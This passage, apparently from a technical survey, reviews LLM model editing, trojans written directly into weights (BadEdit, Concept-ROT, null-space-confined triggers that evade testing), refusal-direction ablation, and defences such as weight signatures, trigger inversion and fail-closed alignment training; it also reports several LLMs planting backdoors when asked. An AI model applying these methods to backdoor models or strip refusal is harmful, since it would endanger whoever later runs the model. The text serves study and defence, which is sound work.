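GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are now old, and later tests of ROME have been less favorable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Single ROME edits raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 on average in GPT-2 XL, but only from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2 3B.

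An edited fact also often fails to carry over to questions that build on it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, asked GPT-J questions that combine two facts, such as which country contains the world's tallest building. With the best single-layer edit, the model answered 16.1% of them correctly. No single layer suits both facts because the model has to look up the building before the country, so an edit to the first fact works better in an early layer and an edit to the second works better in a late one.

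Damage can build up when an editor changes many facts in sequence. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, had models answer freely and judged their answers by meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, ROME's scores fell quickly towards zero as edits accumulated. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a single ROME edit worked 36% of the time, and the success rate after a long sequence of edits was 1%. Reasoning accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points after ten edits and was close to zero after 100.

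Ren and colleagues attribute this to directions along which activations normally vary very little. Suppose activations vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another. A change of 0.1 is then 1% of the normal variation along the first direction but ten times the normal variation along the second. They found that larger relative changes went with worse results for ROME but not for a newer method, AlphaEdit. The size of the relative change therefore can't be the whole explanation.

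Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that repeated edits also make the edited matrices larger, so the layers that contain them increasingly override the rest of the model. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once, the matrices in Llama 3 8B grew to more than ten times their original size. By limiting this growth and stopping the search for each new value earlier, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits without reducing performance on general tests. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that remained effective through 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. These editors rescale each update using running statistics from earlier updates, and they collapsed without this step.

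An attacker with the right method can therefore change thousands of facts. Even an old method can change one fact quickly, since Gupta and colleagues measured under ten seconds per edit for every editor they timed in this family.

### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raise the main objection to treating ROME's success as evidence that causal tracing had found where models store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at several layers, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

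Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At the layer that ROME edits by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing located many facts outside the range of layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to those facts within that range still worked.

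One weakness of this test is that edits succeeded more than 96% of the time, on average, at every layer tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held with other measures of success and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that seem closer to tracing, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all tasks and methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

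Meng and colleagues had found that edits generalised best at the middle layers, where tracing effects were strongest. They averaged over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared results fact by fact. Tracing may therefore help identify layers that suit edits in general without showing where to edit a particular fact. Even the general pattern varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in one of these models and 0.33 in another.

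Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit to one layer may override what other layers contribute.

### Why a cheap edit does not prove that a feature is compact

As a toy example, suppose that ten layers each add 1 to the model's score for "Seattle", and the model gives the answer with the highest score. An editor changes one layer so that it also adds 11 to the score for "Paris". This small edit makes the model answer "Paris" every time, but the original fact was spread over ten layers, and all ten still add to the score for "Seattle".

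Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar with truthfulness in Alpaca 7B. Earlier researchers had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as where it represents truthfulness, and simple edits worked better there than at random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used an optimiser to find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

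A successful edit therefore shows that someone can control a behaviour from a given place, but not that the behaviour depends on that place. The same applies to the refusal direction, where the removal test is better evidence of dependence than the addition test.

### Erasing a signal or writing a stronger one

Removing the refusal direction erases a signal, whereas ROME seems to write a new signal that is stronger than the old one. Gupta et al. found that after editing with a version of ROME, Llama 3 8B gave new facts an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in training. He et al. found that the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely predictions in 46% of cases.

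The old answer can also come back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put text about the old answer, such as a summary of its Wikipedia article, before the question. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B went back to the old answer in 38–62% of cases, depending on the kind of text. These figures overstate how often this would happen in general, because the researchers had selected cases prone to it. The results still show that the old facts were in the model, and the researchers traced them partly to attention heads in later layers.

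The most direct evidence comes from Holmov and colleagues, who asked how changing one layer can override a fact that the model can recall in several ways. They trained a single mask that deletes 10–15% of the weights in the edited matrix, then tested it on edits it had not been trained on. For ROME edits, the mask restored the model's preference for the original answer in 82% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, 79% in Llama 3.2 3B and 68% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same mask worked for many unrelated facts, so it can't have contained their old answers, which must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that later layers attend too strongly to the edit, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output. When they applied the mask during editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

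This suggests that functional redundancy should protect better against erasing than against overwriting. The argument can be set out in steps, using the toy example:

1. Any one of the ten pathways is enough to produce "Seattle", since no other answer has any support. To erase the fact, an attacker therefore has to disable all ten, or twenty if a developer adds ten more.
2. To overwrite the fact, the attacker doesn't need to find any of the pathways. One edit that adds 11 to "Paris" is enough.
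3. If the developer adds ten more pathways, that edit has to add 21 instead. It is still a rank-one edit to one matrix, with larger numbers in it.

The first step fails if all the pathways write along one direction, because a single projection would then erase them together.

This argument is an inference, since neither Holmov and colleagues nor Hase and colleagues varied how redundant a fact was and compared the cost of the two kinds of edit. The part about erasing has some indirect support. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that erased facts partly returned in two small models after researchers erased unrelated ones, though they remained far less likely than before they were erased. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that facts learned in training survive later fine-tuning better than edited facts do. The paper suggests this is because an edit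 sits in one layer, while knowledge from training is spread over many.

Even if an edit succeeds, redundancy could still leave the model less useful to the attacker by forcing them to write a much stronger signal, which tends to do more damage. When He and colleagues copied the same edit into six layers of GPT-J, accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the share of neighbouring facts that survived fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's writing became much more repetitive.

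## Trojans written directly into weights

An attacker can avoid much of this damage by planting a trojan, which takes effect only on inputs that contain its trigger. Attackers have traditionally done this by fine-tuning a model on examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour. Since 2024, researchers have also written trojans directly into the weights, using methods first developed to change facts a model has learned. This takes fewer examples and less time than fine-tuning.

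### From a fact to a trigger

An attacker can turn a ROME edit into a trojan by using a key for the trigger instead of the subject, and a value that leads to the hidden behaviour instead of the new fact. The edited matrix then returns the new value for the trigger and nearly the same values as before for everything else.

A trigger's key is harder to identify than a subject's, because the trigger has to work in any text. Attention mixes information from the surrounding words into each token's vector, so the same trigger produces a different key in each context. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) handled this by fitting one update to several keys, each from a different example. They also included clean versions of the examples to minimize the edit's effect on the underlying task.

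### BadEdit on older and newer models

BadEdit needed only 15 examples. Li, Li and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic, completing facts and replying to a conversation topic. With the trigger present and no worked examples in the prompt, the edited models gave the attacker's chosen kind of answer 96–100% of the time.

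BadEdit took two minutes to edit GPT-2 XL and just over six to edit GPT-J. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL to insert the same trojan for the sentiment task took 1.25 to 2.25 hours and more than 67,000 examples. With only 15 examples, conventional fine-tuning succeeded 74% of the time and lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5% to 33.4%. BadEdit lowered that score only to 44.3%.

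GPT-2 XL's accuracy on clean reviews was 57.8% both before and after the BadEdit edit. This is weak evidence that the edit doesn't harm performance on clean inputs, because guessing would score about 50% and the model had little accuracy to lose. A better test included a few worked examples in the prompt, and accuracy was 86.1% both before and after the edit.

Fine-tuning the edited models on clean data did not reliably remove the trojan. It still worked at least 99.9% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 85–89% of the time in GPT-J after the models were trained on the full clean dataset for the sentiment or news task. A user who adapts a downloaded model to their own task may therefore keep a trojan without knowing it.

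BadEdit did much worse on newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3 4B in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 40% across six tests. The three models have 16, 28 and 36 layers, while GPT-2 XL has 48, which counts against their suggestion that newer models are deeper and so their later layers dilute the edit. A simpler explanation is that they edited two layers in each model, whereas the original experiments edited three. The edited Llama models were also close to chance on clean inputs in three of their four tests, which makes those results hard to interpret. The Qwen results, 11% and 0%, are more informative.

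Li, Liu and colleagues also tried three defences that developers can apply before release to make harmful fine-tuning harder. One reduced BadEdit's best result from 40% to zero, but another raised BadEdit's success rate in a different test from 21% to 40%.

### A concept as the trigger

A trojan's trigger can be a concept instead of a particular word. Grimes and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-ROT*, planted such trojans with a single rank-one edit. If the edit's row vector points along a direction that represents a concept, the edit has a strong effect on any text about that concept, whatever words the text uses. For example, if keys have a component of 5 along this direction when the text is about the concept and 0.1 otherwise, the edit is 50 times stronger on text about the concept.

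This attack relies on a compact feature for its trigger. If the model's activations on texts about related subjects also had a component of 3 along the direction, the trojan would often activate by accident. A concept that the model spreads over several directions should therefore make a less precise trigger.

The edit also worked on models hardened against jailbreak prompts, and it survived later safety training. A tester may come across a common concept by chance, but if the hidden behaviour is to answer harmful requests, a test will reveal the trojan only if it combines the concept with such a request.

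### Edits that leave ordinary behaviour alone

Several earlier trojans of this kind linked the trigger to an agreeable opening such as "Sure", but the model often began that way and then refused or gave harmless advice. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead links the trigger to a direction that separates compliance from refusal, essentially the refusal direction reversed. It also confines the edit to directions that ordinary inputs barely use.

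As a toy example, suppose each key has three numbers, and the third is zero on every ordinary input. The trigger's key is (1, 2, 2). An edit with the row (0, 0, 1) gives a dot product of 2 with the trigger's key and 0 with every ordinary key. The edited model therefore computes exactly what the original did on ordinary inputs, and no number of tests on those inputs can reveal the edit.

Real activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so Yin and colleagues treated the least-used directions as empty. The edit therefore has a small effect on ordinary inputs, and that effect could be larger on inputs unlike the ones they sampled.

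They compared their trojan with refusal ablation, which removes the refusal direction, in Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the average score on three tests (instruction-following, truthfulness and mathematics) as a percentage of the unedited model's score.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Attack success with trigger (%) | Attack success without trigger (%) | Capability kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.0 | 1.4 | 100 |
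| Refusal direction removed | 85.8 | 82.0 | 56.0 |
| Trojan, confined | 53.5 | 2.3 | 98.6 |
| Trojan, not confined | 65.5 | 63.7 | 61.2 |

Without the confinement, the trojan affects almost every input, much as refusal ablation does. The confined version answers fewer harmful requests, but it looks nearly normal until someone uses the trigger. But on another set of harmful requests, attack success without the trigger rose from 17.8% to 25.4%, which a careful tester with the original model might notice.

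Refusal ablation probably damages a model less than the table suggests. If the edited model had scored zero on one of the three tests and kept its full score on the other two, its average would still be 67%. Its average was 56%, so truthfulness or mathematics must have fallen considerably, whereas Arditi and colleagues found only small changes in both. This comparison may have used a cruder version of ablation than theirs.

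In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to individual neurons. They look for dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing on a set of harmless prompts, and rewrite them so that a trigger makes an AI agent take malicious actions. They note that a neuron is dormant only relative to the prompts used to measure it. A tester with very different prompts might therefore activate the altered neurons by chance.

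### Whether language models can write the edit

All of these attacks rely on specialised algorithms. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked whether a general-purpose language model could plant a trojan just by reading and changing the weights. They gave five language models the weights of a small network and a description of the trojan they wanted. The language models could not run the network, compute gradients or see any examples from its task.

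The three targets were a network that recognises handwritten digits, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 that sorts news by topic. Attack success is the percentage of triggered inputs from other classes that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class. The first row shows the networks before editing.

| Editor | Digits: attack success | Images: attack success | Images: clean accuracy | News: attack success | News: clean accuracy |
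|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.3 | 92.0 | 0.9 | 94.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 90.5 | 100 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 83.5 | 0.9 | 94.5 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 100 | 85.8 | 0.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 69.5 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 | 1.3 | 91.6 | 1.0 | 94.8 |

Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. It changed six parameters in the digit network and about 119,000 (0.02%) in the Qwen model. DeepSeek's edit to the image classifier changed the fewest parameters of the four that worked, but it reduced clean accuracy the most.

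These percentages describe the edited networks that Wang, Lu and Li had available. They lacked complete records of every attempt, so they couldn't estimate how often a new request would succeed or an editor would refuse. The Qwen model also only had to choose between four topics, which is much easier to control than a long answer. The study offers little new to an attacker who can already use an editing algorithm. It matters because planting a trojan may come to require less skill, as removing refusal already does.

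### Who is harmed, and how far redundancy would help

People who remove refusal from a model usually want to use it themselves or share it with others who want it. An attacker who plants a trojan wants other people to trust the model. The trojan harms whoever later runs the model, such as a company whose agent takes malicious actions or whose chatbot gives harmful answers to anyone who knows the trigger.

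The attacker therefore has to get a victim to download the model, and the model has to pass whatever tests the victim runs. The position paper *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) points out that people can upload and download modified models without verification. To pass the tests, a trojan needs to preserve ordinary behaviour much more closely than refusal ablation does. According to *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024), a measure of how many dimensions a model's features effectively occupy can predict how easy the model is to edit and how exposed it is to hidden edits.

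Redundant refusal, which gives a model several ways to refuse, can help only against trojans that suppress refusal. It would not stop a trojan that makes a model mislabel reviews, because labeling reviews doesn't call for refusal.

Even where refusal matters, the evidence is mixed. When an earlier method made Llama 2 7B open with agreement, the share of replies that began by complying was 43 percentage points higher than the share that were harmful. Poor answers may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that the model could still go back to refusing after an agreeable opening, as a second pathway would allow. The gap was 14 points with Yin and colleagues' method, which acts on a direction instead of the opening words, so this seems to have happened less often.

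An attacker can also respond to redundancy by writing a stronger signal. If the edit is confined, most of the resulting damage is limited to inputs that contain the trigger. Yin and colleagues found that strengthening their edit raised the attack success rate, at first with almost no loss of capability and then with a mild loss, mainly in instruction-following. They did not test models trained to refuse redundantly, but their results suggest that redundancy would hinder trojans less than it hinders the removal of refusal.

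### Checking where a model came from

The victim runs the model, so defences that a user could switch off become useful again. The most direct defence is to compare the weights with a trusted copy of the original. Subtracting one set from the other reveals every changed weight, even if behavioural tests don't detect the edit.

The comparison is much less helpful when the model has also changed for legitimate reasons. In Wang, Lu and Li's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning changed more than 99.99% of the weights in the small Qwen model. An attacker could therefore hide an edit by fine-tuning the model afterwards, and BadEdit's trojans mostly survived such training. Compression causes a similar problem. A user could compress the original in the same way and compare the two results, but only if the process gives the same output every time. Yin and colleagues recommend reproducible build processes,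 which would make this check possible.

They also recommend signed releases. A developer computes a cryptographic signature from the weight file, and the user's software checks it after downloading, without needing a second copy of the model. The check fails if anyone has changed even one weight since the file was signed. Yin and colleagues did not test either measure, but signatures detect later changes by design.

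A signature shows who released a file, not whether the model in it is safe. If an insider plants a trojan before the developer signs the file, the signature will still be valid. Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a signed model has to sign the new version themselves, so users have to trust that person too. Signatures also don't stop people from removing refusal from a model, since those people already know they have changed it.

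### Looking for a trojan in the model

Without a trusted original, a user has to look for signs of a trojan in the model itself. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, began TrojAI, a multi-year programme on this problem, in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the detector had other models for reference, but it was much less effective on large ones. Grimes and colleagues suspect that weight analysis could detect their concept trojans. That is plausible for a strong edit to a single matrix, but the TrojAI results give some reason to doubt that it would work on large models.

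Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, but it takes much more computation. The number of possible triggers grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 triggers of one token and 10 billion of two. Inversion methods use the model's internals to avoid trying every one, but a trigger can also be a concept or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

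A detector can also find vulnerabilities that nobody planted. Models sometimes learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these in much the same way as a trojan. Finding one is useful, but it doesn't show that someone has tampered with the model.

Users can also filter inputs. Yin and colleagues tested two input filters and a prompt that reminds the model to behave safely. On Llama 3 8B, these defenses lowered their trojan's success rate from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%, compared with 1.0% for the unedited model. The reminder also made the model refuse more harmless requests. One of the filters removes words that look out of place, so it would probably do little against a trigger that is a concept.

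Reese and colleagues also say that completely removing a trojan without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Existing methods can weaken a trojan, but the user can't be sure that nothing remains. The mask that Holmov and colleagues used to reverse ROME edits might help with trojans written in the same way, but they tested it only on factual edits.

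## Training refusal to survive the loss of a pathway

Ordinary chat models seem to lack the functional redundancy they would need to keep refusing after losing one direction. Since 2024, several groups have trained models to keep refusing after this loss. Some rewrite the refusals in the training data, while others remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it.

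### Self-repair

Language models have some redundancy that nobody designed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated, including when the model was recalling facts. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage the network to develop backups.

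*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair after the loss of single attention heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model compensated imperfectly for removing one. Some of these heads were in the last layer, with no attention or MLP layer after them, so the apparent repair there presumably comes from the rescaling just before the output, not from a backup.

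Neither paper is about refusal. Self-repair would probably do little against refusal ablation, because ablation also erases anything a backup head writes along the removed direction. A backup can protect refusal only if it works through something the edit leaves in place.

### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to remove because refusals are short and formulaic. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful prompts, each paired with a longer answer that gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines and explains why. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary exchanges to keep the models useful.

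They then attacked each trained model with directions estimated from that model. They kept the direction whose removal reduced refusals most, as long as more than 70% of the answers stayed coherent.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, original model (%) | Refusals after ablation, longer refusals (%) | Coherent answers after ablation, longer refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | 89.1 |
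| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |

Ablation also did more damage to two of the retrained models than to the originals. It lowered Llama's MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8 and the smaller Qwen's from 59.6 to 54.4, while the original models lost at most 1.6 points. The smaller Qwen's perplexity nearly doubled, from 26.7 to 49.5. An attacker would be left with a worse model that still refuses most harmful requests. The larger Qwen lost only half a point on MMLU.

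Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation reduced this distance by 38% in the original 1.5B Qwen but by only 13% in the retrained one. The difference was smaller in Llama, where the distance fell by 26% in the original model and 18% in the retrained one.

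Another possible explanation is that Abu Shairah and colleagues looked for refusal too early. They estimated their directions from the prompt, but the retrained models begin their responses with a neutral overview, so at the end of the prompt they are not yet about to refuse. The computation that leads to refusal may now happen several sentences later. If so, the training has moved refusal without spreading it out, and an attacker who looked at the later position might find it as compact as before.

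### Varied openings and stable rank

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) looked at the first word of the refusal. Each training example pushes the model's final activation towards the output vector of the word it should write next. If nearly every refusal begins with "I", nearly every example pushes the activation in the same direction, and the model can learn to refuse along that one direction. Refusals that begin with different words push it in different directions.

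Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank. Take the activations on several harmful prompts, subtract the average activation on harmless ones, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M. Then

stable rank of M = (sum of all squared entries) / (largest sum of squares along any one direction)

Suppose four harmful prompts all give (3, 0). The squared entries sum to 36, all lying along the first axis, so the stable rank is 36/36 = 1. If two prompts give (3, 0) and two give (0, 3), the total is still 36, but no single direction accounts for more than 18, so the stable rank is 36/18 = 2. Removing the strongest direction would erase the whole signal in the first case and half of it in the second.

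The same measure applies to the openings. If a dataset has N refusals and the most common first word appears c times, the stable rank of the openings is N/c. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/60, or about 1.3. If eight different first words each begin ten refusals, it is 8.

The values for activations were much lower. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, samples of 60 prompts gave stable ranks of about 1 to 3. Labunets then compared sets of 80 harmful prompts. The refusals in each set used between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference-in-means direction undid slightly fewer of their refusals.

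That comparison used different prompts for each set, so differences between the prompts might explain the result. In a second experiment, Labunets kept the prompts the same and fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between one and 16 openings. The models were compared once each refused about 60% of the time. More openings were again associated with a higher stable rank and a weaker effect from ablation.

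This change takes little effort, but the evidence comes from one small model and small sets of prompts. If the stable rank is only 2 or 3, a few directions may still carry most of the signal. Labunets did not test attacks that remove several directions, and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

### Training with the known direction removed

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called ReFAT. For each batch of training examples, ReFAT re-estimates the direction from random samples of harmful and harmless prompts. It then sets each harmful prompt's component along that direction to the average for harmless prompts, and adjusts the weights so the model still refuses.

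Yu and colleagues designed ReFAT mainly to defend against jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks tend to suppress the refusal direction, so removing it during training can substitute for searching for new jailbreaks to train against, and takes less compute. When they restored the direction, four kinds of jailbreak became largely ineffective.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related method, DeepRefusal. It calculates one direction before training starts, then removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also trains on replies that have already begun to comply, so the model learns to go back to refusing. In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the success rate of refusal ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%.

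The result for Llama 2 7B was less reassuring. Removing the original model's refusal direction no longer worked (0.0% success), but when Xie and colleagues estimated a new direction from the defended model, removing it succeeded 36.9% of the time. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and attacks the defended model itself, would use the new direction.

Another set of runs on Llama 3 8B shows how misleading the old direction can be. The first column below gives the probability that training selects a layer for removal, and then a token within that layer.

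| Removal probability | Attack success, original direction (%) | Attack success, new direction (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

When the probability was 0.3, a developer who tested only the original direction would think the defence mostly worked, but the new direction still removed refusal about three quarters of the time. Presumably refusal had moved to another single direction. Higher probabilities stopped both attacks but made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

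Of the two methods, only ReFAT recalculates the direction during training. Xie and colleagues tried this and found the recalculated directions unstable. Removing a new direction from the resulting model succeeded 75.8% of the time.

ReFAT also did badly in a larger comparison. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks on eight models. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harm was 0.586 with ReFAT and 0.499 with no defence. Against an attack that removes several directions at once, harm was 0.518 with ReFAT and 0.418 with no defence.

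These numbers need some caution because Brugere and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and retrained ReFAT themselves. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. ReFAT's failure may lie partly in the reimplementation. Brugere and colleagues did not test DeepRefusal or longer refusals, but they did test abliteration-resistant tuning, a method from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that simulates the edit during training.

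### Fail-closed alignment step by step

If training blocks only one direction, the model can pass by moving refusal to another one. Coalson and Hong's method, fail-closed alignment, keeps every earlier direction blocked as well:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. Coalson and Hong start from the difference in means and improve it with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimiser.
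2. Add this direction to the list of those already found, and block the whole list at every layer and token whenever the model processes a harmful prompt.
3. Retrain the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts under these conditions. On 4,700 harmless prompts, block nothing and train the model to stay close to its original answers.
4. Return to step 1 with the retrained model. After ten rounds, keep the version with the lowest attack success rate on a separate set of prompts.

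Removing the directions on a list one at a time can fail to block them all, because removing one can reintroduce part of another. Suppose the list contains r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an activation is (2, 1, 3). Removing r₁ gives (0, 1, 3), and then removing r₂ gives (−0.48, 0.36, 3), which has a component along r₁ again. Coalson and Hong instead remove every combination of the listed directions at once, which leaves (0, 0, 3).

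The researchers had each model write its own training refusals because they expected another model's refusals to teach it a different style instead of a new mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, using ready-made answers from other sources increased both the attack success rate and over-refusal.

### How well the trained models hold up

To check for functional redundancy, Coalson and Hong took the trained Llama 3 8B and removed the ten directions found during training, one after another, without putting any back. The attack success rate rose from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a variant that blocked only the newest direction in each round. Its attack success rate climbed steadily to 97% as they removed its directions.

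Both versions had five directions that, when added, clearly made the model refuse harmless requests. So the addition test couldn't show which model was redundant, as in the earlier toy example of three signals.

This is good evidence that training can create functional redundancy. But removing those ten directions is a fairly easy test, because it is close to the condition the model trained under. Removing newly estimated directions is a harder test. The next table gives attack success rates for the difference-in-means direction and for one found by the optimiser.

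| Model | Difference in means: original (%) | Difference in means: trained (%) | Optimised: original (%) | Optimised: trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5 | 1.5 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |

The trained models average 2.5%. The worst result is 17%, for Llama 3 8B, which lost almost nothing when all ten known directions were removed. Optimisation can therefore still find a partly effective direction that training missed.

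DeepRefusal averaged about 12% on the same tests and reached 37.5% for the optimised direction in Llama 3 8B. Continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors for the input words and doesn't target refusal directions, averaged 5.5%. So a model can become fairly resistant to losing one direction without training designed to produce redundancy.

Coalson and Hong also looked for individual neurons that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks, and disabled them. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks. The trained models generally lost about 19% of their accuracy before the attack success rate first passed 85%. The trained Llama 3 8B reached only 78% after losing nearly a quarter of its accuracy. The attack still works on most of the trained models, but it leaves the attacker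 with a noticeably worse model.

In the main tests, which covered five models and six kinds of jailbreak prompt, fail-closed alignment reduced the average attack success rate from 28.4% to 1.6%. Latent adversarial training, which trains the model against harmful changes to its activations, reduced it to 2.1%. The difference between the two methods falls just short of statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Fail-closed alignment preserved more ordinary behaviour, with an average compliance rate of 88.5% on harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

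The jailbreak results also held for Granite 4.1 8B, which IBM released in 2026. Fail-closed training lowered the average success rate of attacks from 46.0% to 1.9%. DeepRefusal lowered it to 0.7%, but the model then answered only 38% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, whereas the fail-closed version answered all of them.

### What the tests leave open

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answer by writing the opening, such as "Sure, here is", and letting the model continue. Fail-closed alignment lowered the average success rate of prefilling across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate fell to 5.5% or less in three of them, but in Llama 3 8B it was still between 83.5% and 87.5%, depending on the length of the opening.

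Llama 3 8B was also the model whose refusal survived the loss of all ten directions, so its refusal still depended on a few output tokens even after it stopped depending on a few directions. DeepRefusal, which includes prefilled openings in its training, reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on the same model from 86.8% to 0.4% in Xie and colleagues' tests. When they left those training examples out, the rate was 83.7%. Developers therefore seem to need separate training to defend against prefilling.

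The number of pathways is also uncertain. In Llama 3 8B, the first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, while the other five barely activated on any prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture, perhaps through nonlinear operations. That would help explain why removing all ten directions had so little effect, but it also means that they shouldn't be counted as ten working pathways.

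In their appendices, Coalson and Hong add tests with scrambled text, repeated sampling and disabled neurons. They don't report tests of harmful fine-tuning, or of an attacker who repeatedly estimates a direction from the edited model and removes it. The repeated attack would be the most informative test of redundancy, because it would show how many rounds the defence lasts and how much capability the model loses over those rounds. They also didn't test models trained to reason at length before answering, which may refuse by different means.

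### A toy calculation of the attacker's cost

Suppose a model has ten pathways, each enough on its own to produce refusal, and that finding and removing one direction costs $5, which is about the upper limit Arditi and colleagues gave for a model with 70 billion parameters.

If the attacker has to find the pathways one at a time, the total cost is 10 × $5 = $50, and n pathways cost n times as much as one. If a single estimate finds all of them, the total stays at about $5, however many pathways the developer adds.

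Whether one estimate is enough depends on how the pathways respond to different prompts. Suppose a model has two pathways, one that reads the first number in an activation and one that reads the second. The model refuses if either number is at least 1. Harmless prompts give (0, 0).

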